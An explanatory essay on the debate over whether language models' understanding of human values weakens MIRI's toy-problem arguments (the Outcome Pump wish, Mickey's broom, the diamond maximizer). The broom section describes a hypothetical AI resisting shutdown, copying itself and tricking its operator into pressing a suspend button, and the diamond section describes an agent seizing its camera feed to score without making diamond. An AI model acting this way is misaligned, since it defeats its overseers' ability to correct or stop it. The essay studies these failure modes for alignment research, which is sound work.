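# Language models' grasp of human values and MIRI's value-specification toy problems

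## What is the disagreement about?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their builders, or people at large, actually want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has argued for about two decades that the problem is very hard and that failing to solve it could mean human extinction. Some of its best-known illustrations are toy problems that predate today's AI: a wish-granting device that gets a woman out of a burning building by blowing the building up, an enchanted broom that floods a room while filling a cauldron, and a machine whose only job is to make diamonds. Language models are newer systems, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to be useful assistants. If someone asks one of these models how to get their mother out of a burning building, the answer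 does not involve blowing the building up. People disagree about whether answers like this should make MIRI more hopeful about alignment.

The disagreement is partly about what MIRI's researchers said would be difficult and partly about what is in fact difficult. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. MIRI could have been wrong about one obstacle and still right that alignment is very hard, or it could have been consistent for twenty years and mistaken throughout.

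### The people

By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next several years on foundational mathematics, but by 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic about that work. Since 2023, MIRI has put much of its effort into warning the public, and it now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment.

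Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, mostly from the late 2000s, led to the community blog LessWrong, where nearly all of this dispute took place. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, is the main author of most of its mathematical research agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. Rob Bensinger works on communications at MIRI. The three have argued much the same thing on this subject, though their views are not identical.

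The challenge came from Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. (Fortune reported that Barnett has since joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.) Barnett's 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, drew its evidence from GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that March.

### A goal written as numbers

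Much of the older writing assumes that an AI's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and that the AI tries to make this number as high as it can. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky compares several ways a fire might end for a woman trapped inside. For three of these outcomes, a utility function might give 100 if she comes out safe, 40 if she comes out badly burned, and 0 if she dies.

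An agent seldom knows which outcome a plan will produce, so it weighs each number by its probability and adds them up:

expected utility of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome under that plan × utility of the outcome)

Suppose waiting for the fire crew gives her a 60% chance of coming out safe, a 10% chance of burns and a 30% chance of death. That plan is worth 60 + 4 + 0 = 64. Sending a neighbour in at once gives chances of 30%, 60% and 10%, which is worth 30 + 24 + 0 = 54, so the agent waits. If "badly burned" were worth 80 instead of 40, waiting would be worth 68 and sending the neighbour 78. The agent would then send the neighbour, even though the order of the three outcomes has not changed. The agent therefore needs the right gaps between the values as well as the right ranking.

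The neighbour might also die in there, and neither sum includes that. An agent with this function would therefore give the neighbour's life no weight, even though it bore the neighbour no ill will. Much of the early worry about AI was about this same problem in an agent powerful enough to bring about outcomes that its programmers never thought to assign a value.

### How people pictured AI before deep learning

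*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter by two MIRI staff members, sets out the older picture. It discusses a proposal to program an AI's goals correctly before the AI improves itself beyond human control. The chapter is about a future design with a utility function over states of the world, and it explicitly excludes the reinforcement learning agents of its day, which sought only reward. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whatever those goals are, so an AI could be intelligent without being honest or modest.

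To show the danger, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power and recognizes only precise specifications. Someone gives it a moral theory, and it enforces that theory everywhere, forever. If the theory tells it to minimize suffering, it could do so by painlessly killing everyone. They conclude that people's values are complex and hard to specify, and that no existing moral theory is safe to give to such a genie.

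The self-improving program in this picture is the seed AI, an early system that rewrites itself until it is far more capable than its programmers. When the programmers write the seed's goal, it understands very little, so they cannot just tell it to be good and rely on it to work out what they mean. By the time it can work that out, it already has a goal, and judged by that goal, switching to a different one would usually be a mistake. In a passage from a 2013 essay that Barnett quotes, Bensinger made the point that the programmers' imperfect grasp of human value continues to determine what the superintelligence does, long after it understands human value better than they did.

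MIRI's technical agenda, in another passage Barnett quotes, suggests that a program might learn human values the way programs learn to recognize pictures of cats, from examples instead of a rule that nobody knows how to write down. So not everyone at MIRI expected somebody to write out human morality by hand. Somebody would still have to design the learning process and connect what it learned to the part of the system that chose its actions.

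### How a language model gets made

A language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. Developers feed it text, and at each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Because so much human writing is about what people want, fear, regret and forgive, a network has to learn a lot about those things to predict the writing well.

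A pretrained language model continues text but is not yet a good assistant. In a common next step, people compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a variant, another AI compares the answers, guided by written principles. The reward model typically starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so it should contain whatever that model had already learned, as a commenter on Barnett's post pointed out. Developers also train recent models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

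Nobody writes down the finished model's goal in this process. Developers do write penalty formulas, instructions for raters, and sometimes long documents about the character they hope the model will have. All of this is used to adjust the weights, but none of it becomes a utility function inside the network that someone could inspect. In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky called deep learning "incredibly opaque" and counted its success as bad news for alignment. Another commenter objected that developers can read and change every weight, and a third replied that access to the weights is not the same as understanding them.

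Language models have also changed the expected order of events. In the seed AI story, a system that understands human values arrives at about the same time as a system nobody can control, which is too late to help write the goal. But language models could discuss ethics sensibly while still well short of superintelligence. Bensinger has acknowledged, in a remark Barnett quotes, that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language this well so early, but the implications are disputed.

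### Knowing, reporting and caring

The participants talk past one another for much of the argument, mostly because a phrase like "AI understands human values" can express three different claims.

One part of the disagreement is about whether a system knows what people value. It does if it can predict their judgements, such as which outcomes they would welcome, which would horrify them, and what they meant by a clumsy request. This knowledge doesn't require goodwill, since a competent swindler also knows what the victim values.

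Another is about a *usable function*. The builders can give it a description of an outcome, and it reliably reports how good people would think that outcome is. As Barnett reads MIRI's writings, the institute called the task of producing such a function value identification or value specification. Barnett argues that knowledge inside a system does not automatically provide this function, because the system might lie or say nothing when asked. Similarly, the swindler's knowledge doesn't help the victim's family unless they can get honest answers from the swindler.

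The remaining claim is about *caring*, which means that the system's own choices aim at what people value. An appraiser can accurately tell a family what every object in their house means to them and what it would sell for, without caring what happens to any of it. The family has had the use of an excellent function, but that doesn't mean the appraiser would run into a fire to save their photographs.

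Yudkowsky distinguished knowing from caring in a comment under Barnett's post, where he wrote that getting something into an AI's predictive model differs from getting it into the AI's preferences. Barnett accepts that distinction, but his argument concerns the usable function, which falls between the two and is easy to mistake for either. A commenter in the same thread suggested that Barnett took MIRI to have said that an externally usable value function was hard to get, and took GPT-4 to supply one. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate.

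The disagreement is harder to follow because people use "value specification" in two senses. One commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes it to mean specifying human values as the AI's goals, so that the AI comes to share them. No amount of good advice from GPT-4 would count as solving that problem, because the AI must also care about those values. In what follows, the term has Barnett's narrower sense of producing a function or procedure that the builders can use to distinguish outcomes people value from those they do not. This does not require the AI to care, so good advice is relevant evidence.

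Caring is the least clear of the three. It is not obvious what would show that a network prefers something rather than merely predicting text in which somebody prefers it, and one commenter under Barnett's post pressed Yudkowsky on this. Another, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences. He saw the problem as whether powerful systems would do so *robustly*, meaning without also caring about other things that get in the way, in situations unlike their training, and under much heavier optimization. Two people can therefore agree about how a model behaves today and still disagree about whether it cares.

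### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers commonly draw a similar distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective, rather than something else that happened to score well in training. Outer alignment fails if a developer rewards a cleaning robot for an absence of *visible* dirt and the robot learns to push dirt under the carpet. Inner alignment fails if the developer rewards real cleanliness but the robot, trained only in rooms with blue floors, learns to seek out blue floors instead.

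The usable function corresponds only loosely to outer alignment, and caring only loosely to inner alignment, though people in this dispute often classify them that way. A function that builders can consult is not yet a training objective, and it might answer ordinary questions well yet break down if a system were trained on it. Inner alignment is relative to the objective, so a system that faithfully pursues a bad objective is inner-aligned but does not care about people. Neither term covers knowing. Both terms also presuppose a system that learns its goal through training, whereas in the seed AI picture programmers put the goal in directly. Yudkowsky has objected to applying them to the 2007 essay, because they came into use years after he wrote it and he does not think they divide the problem cleanly.

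### The dispute in dates

Barnett first made the argument in a LessWrong comment on April 20, 2023, about five weeks after GPT-4 came out. In the full post, published on October 5, 2023, he concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should probably see alignment as somewhat easier than they had before. Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied in the comments, where Yudkowsky insisted that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements.

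In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a signed disclaimer to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand human values. He said the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of those values, roughly the length of their shortest full description, which matters for what an AI would have to *want*. The disclaimer names nobody. Barnett's post now opens by asking readers not to interpret him as making the claim that Yudkowsky denies.

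About a year after publishing the post, Barnett stood by its content but regretted its wording. He also restated one of its main ideas, though he said the new version was not identical to the original. He said that around 2015, people who wrote about AI safety commonly expected a general AI to be given a specific goal and pursue it rigidly, even if the goal was flawed, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This version depends more on how a model acts on instructions than on whether it can report what is good.

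## What were the burning-building wish and the cauldron meant to show?

In both stories, someone gives a powerful device a goal that leaves out most of what they care about, and the device, working correctly, achieves the goal in a way that harms what they left out. The burning-building story is mainly about how much a goal would have to include. The cauldron story adds a formula for choosing actions, which makes it easier to see how a modest goal could lead to extreme behaviour.

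### How the Outcome Pump works

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The reader uses a wheelchair and cannot go in, but has an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the reader specifies heads and then flips a coin, the only history that lasts is one in which the coin lands heads.

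The Pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the user sets a 99% chance of a reset if a coin lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. The Pump then resets nearly all the histories in which the coin lands heads but few of those in which it lands tails, so a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in 100. Yudkowsky calls the rule that sets these chances the future function. It works much like a utility function, since the user scores the outcomes and the Pump makes high-scoring ones more likely.

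The Pump has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software, but it has no mind and takes no instructions in English. The user therefore holds up a photograph, has the software pick out the mother's whole body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why. The Pump in effect multiplies each future's ordinary probability by its chance of avoiding a reset.

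| What happens to her | Probability without the Pump | Chance of no reset | Probability with the Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 90% | 1 in a billion | 0.009% |
| A firefighter carries her 30 metres | 9.9% | 1 in a million | about 1% |
| An explosion throws her 150 metres | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | about 99% |

A rescue is 99 times as likely as an explosion without the Pump, but the Pump makes the explosion about 100 times as likely as the rescue, because the explosion moves her farther and the function measures only distance.

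Yudkowsky also gives the device an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, whatever future function the user has set, which ought to rule out any outcome that would horrify them. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. Their death prevents the button press that the Pump was set to avoid.

### Why patches fail

The user might try to forbid explosions by making a reset nearly certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's continuation, the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could forbid falls too, but would still be excluding bad outcomes one at a time.

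A human rescuer doesn't need these prohibitions. The user rejects the explosion because they foresee that their mother would die, but the Pump receives only the resulting ban, without the judgement behind it. To cover every case with bans, the user would have to judge every possible future in advance.

People also overlook bad plans because such plans would never occur to them. Yudkowsky gives the example of early biologists who expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

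*Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky wrote much of his technical material in the mid-2010s, describes the general pattern. If programmers penalize an AI's highest-scoring plan, the new highest-scoring plan is often a close variant that just escapes the penalty. In the page's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it plans to give them cocaine instead. After several more bans, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and later to run an advertising campaign for it. As the AI becomes more capable, it has more plans to choose from, and some fall just outside the existing bans.

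This happens only when the AI searches for plans based on their results, in a setting too complex for anyone to list the alternatives, and without an exact definition of success. A chess programmer can't list all the good moves either, but can define checkmate exactly, and so doesn't need an endless series of patches.

Nobody has an exact definition of a good rescue. The user would rather a firefighter led their mother out than a giant purple monster seized her. They would let the family dog die to save her, but would prefer to avoid it. Yudkowsky asks whether her life would be worth the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. A person's judgements on all such questions have a finite description, but it may be long. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

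Yudkowsky does allow one short wish. If a genie already shares all of the user's criteria, the user can safely ask it to do whatever they should wish for. The wish can be short only because the genie already has everything the user would otherwise have to specify.

The conclusion is probably too strong for limited jobs. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that an adequate description of curing cancer without killing patients or causing other harm might be simpler than a description of everything people value. But it says this might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

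### Complexity of value

Arbital's *Complexity of value* generalizes the lesson of the wish. It claims that if programmers had to complete an AI's preferences before switching it on, and the AI could learn nothing more from people afterwards, those preferences would have to contain a large amount of information for the AI to do acceptably well. This goes beyond the claim that an AI could have bad goals, because programmers might easily avoid bad goals if good ones were very simple.

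Arbital breaks the thesis into three claims: human values involve many independent facts, no short principle generates those facts, and a description with a small error can lose most of what matters.

For the first, it cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These often go together in ordinary life. For example, giving people more freedom may make them happier. But a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have no reason to provide freedom if it could produce more happiness by keeping brains permanently in a state of bliss.

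The argument that no short principle can capture human values relies partly on counting. There are far more possible strings of 1,000 bytes than strings of 990 bytes or fewer, so hardly any 1,000-byte strings can be compressed to 990 bytes. This applies to strings chosen at random, but human values came from evolution and culture and might have much more structure. The history of failed attempts, including Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, is better evidence, but as Arbital acknowledges, it does not prove that every such attempt must fail.

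The claim about small errors is the most uncertain. In Arbital's example, a full description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI with only 950 of them might produce no value at all. It might get everything about a good life right except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it. That omission would leave nothing of value, but a description that left out adventure might still preserve most of what people care about. The damage depends on which part is missing, and the programmers may not know which part that is.

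Arbital also contrasts values with factual reasoning. A system that learns to answer many kinds of factual questions may pick up general principles of reasoning that work on new ones. If no similarly general principles underlie values, an AI that does well on a varied set of moral problems may still get an unfamiliar one wrong.

The complexity of value thesis applies only to direct descriptions of what is good. According to a reply under the Arbital page, it does not rule out indirect methods, such as an AI that learns values from labelled examples, asks about ambiguities or models what its users want. Another indirect method is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to aim an AI at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. So the thesis is a good argument against writing values out by hand, but it does not show that no machine could acquire them.

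One commenter doubted that the thesis mattered much in practice, since nobody should commit irrevocably to a specific description of human values. The reply was that the same difficulty could arise in small tasks, such as getting an AI to paint every car pink without filling galaxies with pink cars.

### Filling the cauldron

The cauldron example also starts with a seemingly small job. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and then can't make it stop. Yudkowsky (2016) used the scene in *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford, and Soares used it again at Google in 2017. The transcript of the Google talk, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, treats the broom as if it were running a program that Mickey had written.

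The program contains a scoring rule with only two entries. Soares compares it with a sketch of what Mickey himself cares about.

| Outcome | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|
| The cauldron is full | 1 | 1 |
| The cauldron is empty | 0 | 0 |
| The workshop floods | not counted | −10 |
| It's funny | not counted | +0.2 |
| Someone gets killed | not counted | −1,000,000 |
| A whole lot more | not counted | various |

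The broom calculates an expected score for each action it considers. Because the only scores are 1 and 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. The broom then picks an action with a relatively high expected score. Soares calls this step "sorta-argmax". Argmax means finding the input that gives the highest output, and he adds "sorta" because a real system would not have time to check every action.

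MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of the Stanford talk, identifies two difficulties. One is that the broom's rule omits most of what Mickey cares about. The talk explains that this might not matter at first, because if the broom could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, the same action would be best under both its rule and Mickey's. The best actions differ once the broom has other options, such as continuing to pour. A rule can therefore work well in a weak system and fail when the system becomes more capable.

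The other difficulty is that the broom always benefits from a little more certainty. Its goal looks limited, since no amount of water can earn it more than 1 point. But it can never be completely sure of that point. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a set of slides on the same material, compares a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron with a 99.99% chance:

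expected score at 99.9% = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

expected score at 99.99% = 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 0 = 0.9999

The improvement is worth 0.0009. That is tiny, but the rule attaches no cost to another pail of water, so the broom keeps pouring.

Suppose Mickey adds his 10-point penalty for a flood, and the extra pouring would raise the chance of a flood by one percentage point (an invented figure). The expected penalty is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is more than a hundred times the gain, so the broom stops pouring. But if it could brace the cauldron with planks from a neighbour's floor, and this also raised the expected score by 0.0009, to 0.9999, without causing a flood, the broom would tear up the floor. Mickey could add a penalty for that too, but he would again be adding penalties for one harm at a time.

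Very large penalties can also cause problems. If each death subtracts a million points, a gain of 0.0009 points justifies raising the chance that someone dies by less than one in a billion, so the broom would be extremely careful around people. But the penalty as written applies to every death, whatever the cause, so the broom would have a much stronger reason to prevent fatal accidents all over the world than to fill the cauldron. Soares makes a similar objection to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not allow a human to come to harm. A robot that followed it strictly would have to keep intervening against the slightest risks.

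Each difficulty makes the other worse. If the broom had Mickey's complete scoring rule, it would stop when making the cauldron more certain to be full would do more harm, of any kind, than the added certainty was worth. And if it stopped once the cauldron was very probably full, most of the gaps in its rule would never matter.

### Trying to make the broom stop

One remedy is to give the broom a goal it can finish. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* suggests asking for a policy that has at least a 95% chance of making the cauldron at least 90% full. The broom could find such a policy, carry it out and do nothing more. But flooding the whole workshop would also meet the goal, and the goal gives the broom no reason to prefer a less destructive plan.

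Another approach is to have the agent account for its own effort. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that searching for a better plan uses up resources, so an agent that takes this into account may search less even while it maximizes expected utility. If each extra pail took 0.001 points off the broom's score, for example, a gain of 0.0009 would no longer be worth it. This weakens the argument that any maximizer will go to extremes. But it discourages plans that take a lot of effort, and harmful plans can take little. The neighbour's floor would still be at risk if the planks were easy to reach.

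Yudkowsky considers penalizing the broom for its overall impact on the world. If the penalty counts how many things an action affects, it may work while the broom has a crude model of physics. Once the broom learns about gravity, it will calculate that every movement affects every particle, and the penalty will no longer distinguish one action from another. Yudkowsky also considers a penalty based on how far everything moves from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. An AI that cured a patient's cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, because that would keep the world closer to how it would have been without the AI's action.

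In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom by attacking it and ends up with many brooms. Soares calls this realistic too, for a system that models its surroundings well enough. Shutting the broom down would make a full cauldron less likely, so even without a survival instinct, a capable broom with the original rule has a reason to prevent shutdown, perhaps by making copies of itself.

Suppose Mickey adds a suspend button and changes the rule so that the broom gets 1 point for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 point for being suspended once the button is on. If the broom can fill the cauldron with 99.9% reliability but suspend itself with 99.999% reliability (both figures are invented), its expected score is higher with the button on, so it has a reason to trick Mickey into pressing it. If suspension were less reliable than filling the cauldron, the broom would have a reason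 to keep Mickey away from the button.

Mickey could cancel the difference by adding a constant to the score for suspension:

constant = best expected score from filling − best expected score from suspending = 0.999 − 0.99999 = −0.00099

The broom now expects a utility of 0.999 whether or not Mickey presses the button, so it gains nothing by influencing his choice or by keeping the button working. According to MIRI, the new rule amounts to treating the chance of a press as zero, so the broom would accept a software update that deleted the button's code, or build helpers that ignored the button.

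Soares wanted a rule that would let the operators switch the system's goal, give the system no incentive to control the switch, and give it an incentive to avoid breaking the switch by accident. In 2017 he knew of no such rule. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is willing to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. Understanding Mickey's wishes better would not be enough to make the broom corrigible, because the broom could know exactly why he wanted to press the button and still score higher by stopping him.

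### Choosing the objective and connecting the optimizer

Soares uses a diagram to separate learning an objective from optimizing for it. People begin with an intended value function, V, which is what they actually want. V is too complicated to write by hand, so a learning process has to produce an objective function, U, for the AI to use. An optimizer then searches for actions with a high expected U. Soares says the critical work is mostly designing the learning process and making sure that the optimizer is "correctly hooked up" to the resulting U.

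With the broom, a failure in the learning process would produce a U that left out floods, and the optimizer would then competently pursue that flawed objective. If the connection failed, U might describe Mickey's wishes perfectly while the broom's actions served some other goal. Soares expected both parts to be difficult, and thought the most neglected and important safety problems were in the optimizer. He cited natural selection as evidence that a connection can fail, since it selected humans only for passing on their genes and yet produced people who use birth control. Barnett later used the same division to argue that MIRI had worried about both parts.

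A mistake about values is also harder to correct than a mistake about facts. If the broom wrongly believes its pail has no hole, the cauldron stays empty and the broom scores poorly, so it has a reason to find the error. But if its objective leaves out floods, it can flood the workshop and still get a perfect score, so it has no similar reason to correct the objective.

Soares discusses whether giving instructions in plain English could solve the problem, since an advanced AI would presumably understand what people meant. He answers that this understanding would be in the AI's world model, the part that represents how things are and predicts what will happen, and would not automatically change the AI's objective. The AI might do what people meant while this helped it score well, but it might later find a better way to score. Soares adds that nobody knew how to turn "do what I mean" into precise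 code, and that an AI trained to value doing what people meant might learn something close enough to pass in training but badly wrong elsewhere.

### What the stories assume

Complexity of value is a claim about what people care about, so it doesn't depend on how anyone builds an AI. But predicting an exploding building or a flooded workshop from it takes further assumptions.

Both stories assume that somebody has written down an explicit goal, and the lesson about patches depends heavily on this assumption. Muehlhauser and Helm made it too, but developers of language models mostly do not write goals of this kind. In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky gave a reason to use utility functions anyway. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose could keep paying to travel in circles. An advanced agent that avoids such waste will behave as if it has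 a utility function, whether or not anyone wrote one. That function need not be short. The broom's troubles come from a function with only two entries, but the function that describes a considerate assistant might include everything on Mickey's list.

A commenter on Arbital's page about patches took the pattern as a reason not to build AIs that maximize explicit goals, and doubted that sensible researchers would try. The reply was that other designs would probably end up maximizing something too. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could infer the missing prohibitions from enough examples without learning to manipulate the people who provide those examples. If it could, the number of patches would matter much less, because nobody would have to think of them all.

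The stories also assume a literal optimizer that searches widely and picks whichever option scores best. The broom's pursuit of certainty and its resistance to suspension depend on this assumption. Learning the goal from examples does not remove these problems, because a strong optimizer can exploit gaps in a learned goal as well as in a written one. The problems are less likely in a system that sticks to familiar plans or stops when the job is done, as a human servant would after filling the cauldron.

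Finally, neither device **acts on the speaker's intent**, though for different reasons. The Pump has no information about intent. The claim that a safe wish must include an entire morality depends on this, because a device that could draw on the user's own judgement would need a much shorter instruction. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AI systems by how well they understand what their users want. At the lowest level, users who ask for a cure for cancer may have to veto plans that kill the patient. At the next level, the AI has some background understanding of what people care about.

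Soares's argument is compatible with the broom understanding Mickey very well, because the scoring rule refers only to the cauldron and would produce the same behaviour whether or not the broom understood him. So a machine that understands English would not have the Pump's problem, but it could still have the broom's if its understanding did not affect which actions it chose.

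## What was the diamond maximizer meant to isolate?

Mickey's broom goes wrong partly because its rule leaves out almost everything Mickey cares about. The diamond maximizer is a toy problem whose goal is simple enough to write down in full. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a description of a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Nobody wants that outcome, but if even this program is hard to describe, complexity of value can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard.

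### A goal with nothing left out

In diamond, each carbon atom shares electrons with four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky's definition scores a whole history of the universe by how many atoms do this and for how long:

utility of a history = sum over all carbon atoms of (time the atom spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms)

A carbon atom here means any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The time is what a clock travelling with the atom would show, so observers moving at different speeds get the same total. A thousand atoms that stay bonded for ten years add 10,000 atom-years, the same as 10,000 atoms bonded for one year.

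The goal of making as much diamond as possible needs no extra clauses, unlike the burning-building wish, which needed them for the mother's health, the family dog and much else. Any high-scoring plan the agent finds, even one nobody foresaw, produces a lot of diamond. With unlimited computing power, the program can also check every plan and every theory of the world by brute force, so whoever solves the problem only has to specify what the computer should calculate.

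Several difficulties remain in the full version, where the computer is a physical object. The agent has to recognize that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would end its diamond-making. It may meet other agents that can predict its choices, and it may build new agents to help it. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* also describes an easier version, in which the computer sits outside the physical world and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it, and no similar agents exist. That probably leaves ontology identification as the main difficulty, which means connecting a goal stated in one description of the world to the right things in a different or better description.

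### Diamonds and pictures of diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* begins with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its sensory data, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and drops those that predict badly. It then picks the actions that the remaining programs predict will bring the most reward, which it receives as one of its inputs.

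To make AIXI maximize diamond, its designers would have to replace its reward with the amount of diamond. But AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs, and the only part of them with a known meaning is the output, such as a predicted stream of webcam data. Even if one of these programs contained a perfect model of every atom on Earth, the designers wouldn't know which of its bits represented carbon. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program predicts the webcam data by simulating another universe whose superintelligent inhabitants are good at guessing it. Any concept of diamond in that program would be somewhere in the inhabitants' thoughts.

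The designers could score the webcam images instead, since they do know what those mean. The agent would then do best by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera, or by building a machine to take over the feed. Either would earn a perfect score without making any diamond. The designers need a goal that refers to the world outside the camera.

### From atoms to nuclei

One way to get such a goal is to allow only hypotheses that the designers can understand. Suppose they know chemistry but not nuclear physics. They restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms, and each atom in its model has a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The scoring rule counts carbon atoms (type 6) whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms, and the agent can run this count on any future it considers.

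Then the agent sees the results of experiments that reveal the nucleus. The common-sense response is to redefine carbon as atoms whose nuclei have six protons and carry on making diamond. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* but offers no candidate formula for it. The agent can't take the step on its own, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest explanation it can find is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do.

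Admitting nuclear hypotheses wouldn't help if the rule still counted only type-6 atoms. The agent compares two plans like this:

advantage of plan A over plan B = sum over hypotheses of (probability × (diamond counted under A − diamond counted under B))

Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that the world is made of nuclei (the numbers are invented). Plan A would turn a mountain of coal into diamond. Plan B would leave the coal alone but add one atom of diamond in the unlikely universe of indivisible atoms. The rule finds no type-6 atoms in the nuclear world, so the mountain counts for nothing:

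advantage of A = 0.999999 × (0 − 0) + 0.000001 × (0 − 1) = −0.000001

The agent chooses plan B. Because it has learned the truth about physics, its choices depend entirely on a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false.

Modern designers could write the rule in terms of protons, but physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental. The problem could also appear long before any new physics. A practical agent would model an aeroplane in terms of wings for most purposes and atoms for a few. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamond, a rule written for the old representation could no longer identify diamond correctly.

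Rebinding can also raise questions that can't be answered with facts alone. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 and forms the same bonds. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but designers who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether they meant to include it. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people know that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. So a little of the complexity that the diamond goal was meant to avoid comes back when its terms turn out to have parts. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its goal defines programmers as things made of indivisible atoms, it will have the same problem identifying them.

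### Keeping the goal after a rewrite

An agent that can improve its own code also has to keep its goal while the rest of the code changes. It has good reason to try, because a successor with a different goal would make less diamond.

That reason does not give the agent a way to check a successor, especially one that will be smarter and will think of things the agent hasn't. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove the general claim that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acts only on what it can prove therefore can't certify a successor simply on the grounds that the successor reasons by the same rules. A workable agent probably has to accept something weaker than proof, and then the risk of a small error at each rewrite has to stay low over a very long series of rewrites.

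### Would a learned concept avoid the problem?

A commenter on the ontology page thought much of the difficulty was "an artifact of the toy example". Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model of the world, which everyone agrees would not work for real values. If a system had instead learned what "programmer" meant from experience, the same learning process could work out what the word meant under a new theory of physics. The commenter still thought getting an agent to care about things in the real world was a genuine problem, but found the toy example a strange way to approach it.

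Language models have made that objection more persuasive. Without being given a definition of diamond, they learned from text that diamonds go in engagement rings, that diamonds are made of carbon, and that carbon atoms have nuclei. They can move between these descriptions in a single answer. Similarly, people still wanted diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus, and they didn't need a formula for utility rebinding.

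John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that learning leaves a harder question open. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they infer rather than sense, which statisticians call latent variables. A tree is one, since the eye receives only light, and a stranger's happiness is another. People also care about how these things really are. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy wants it to be true, even if they will never find out.

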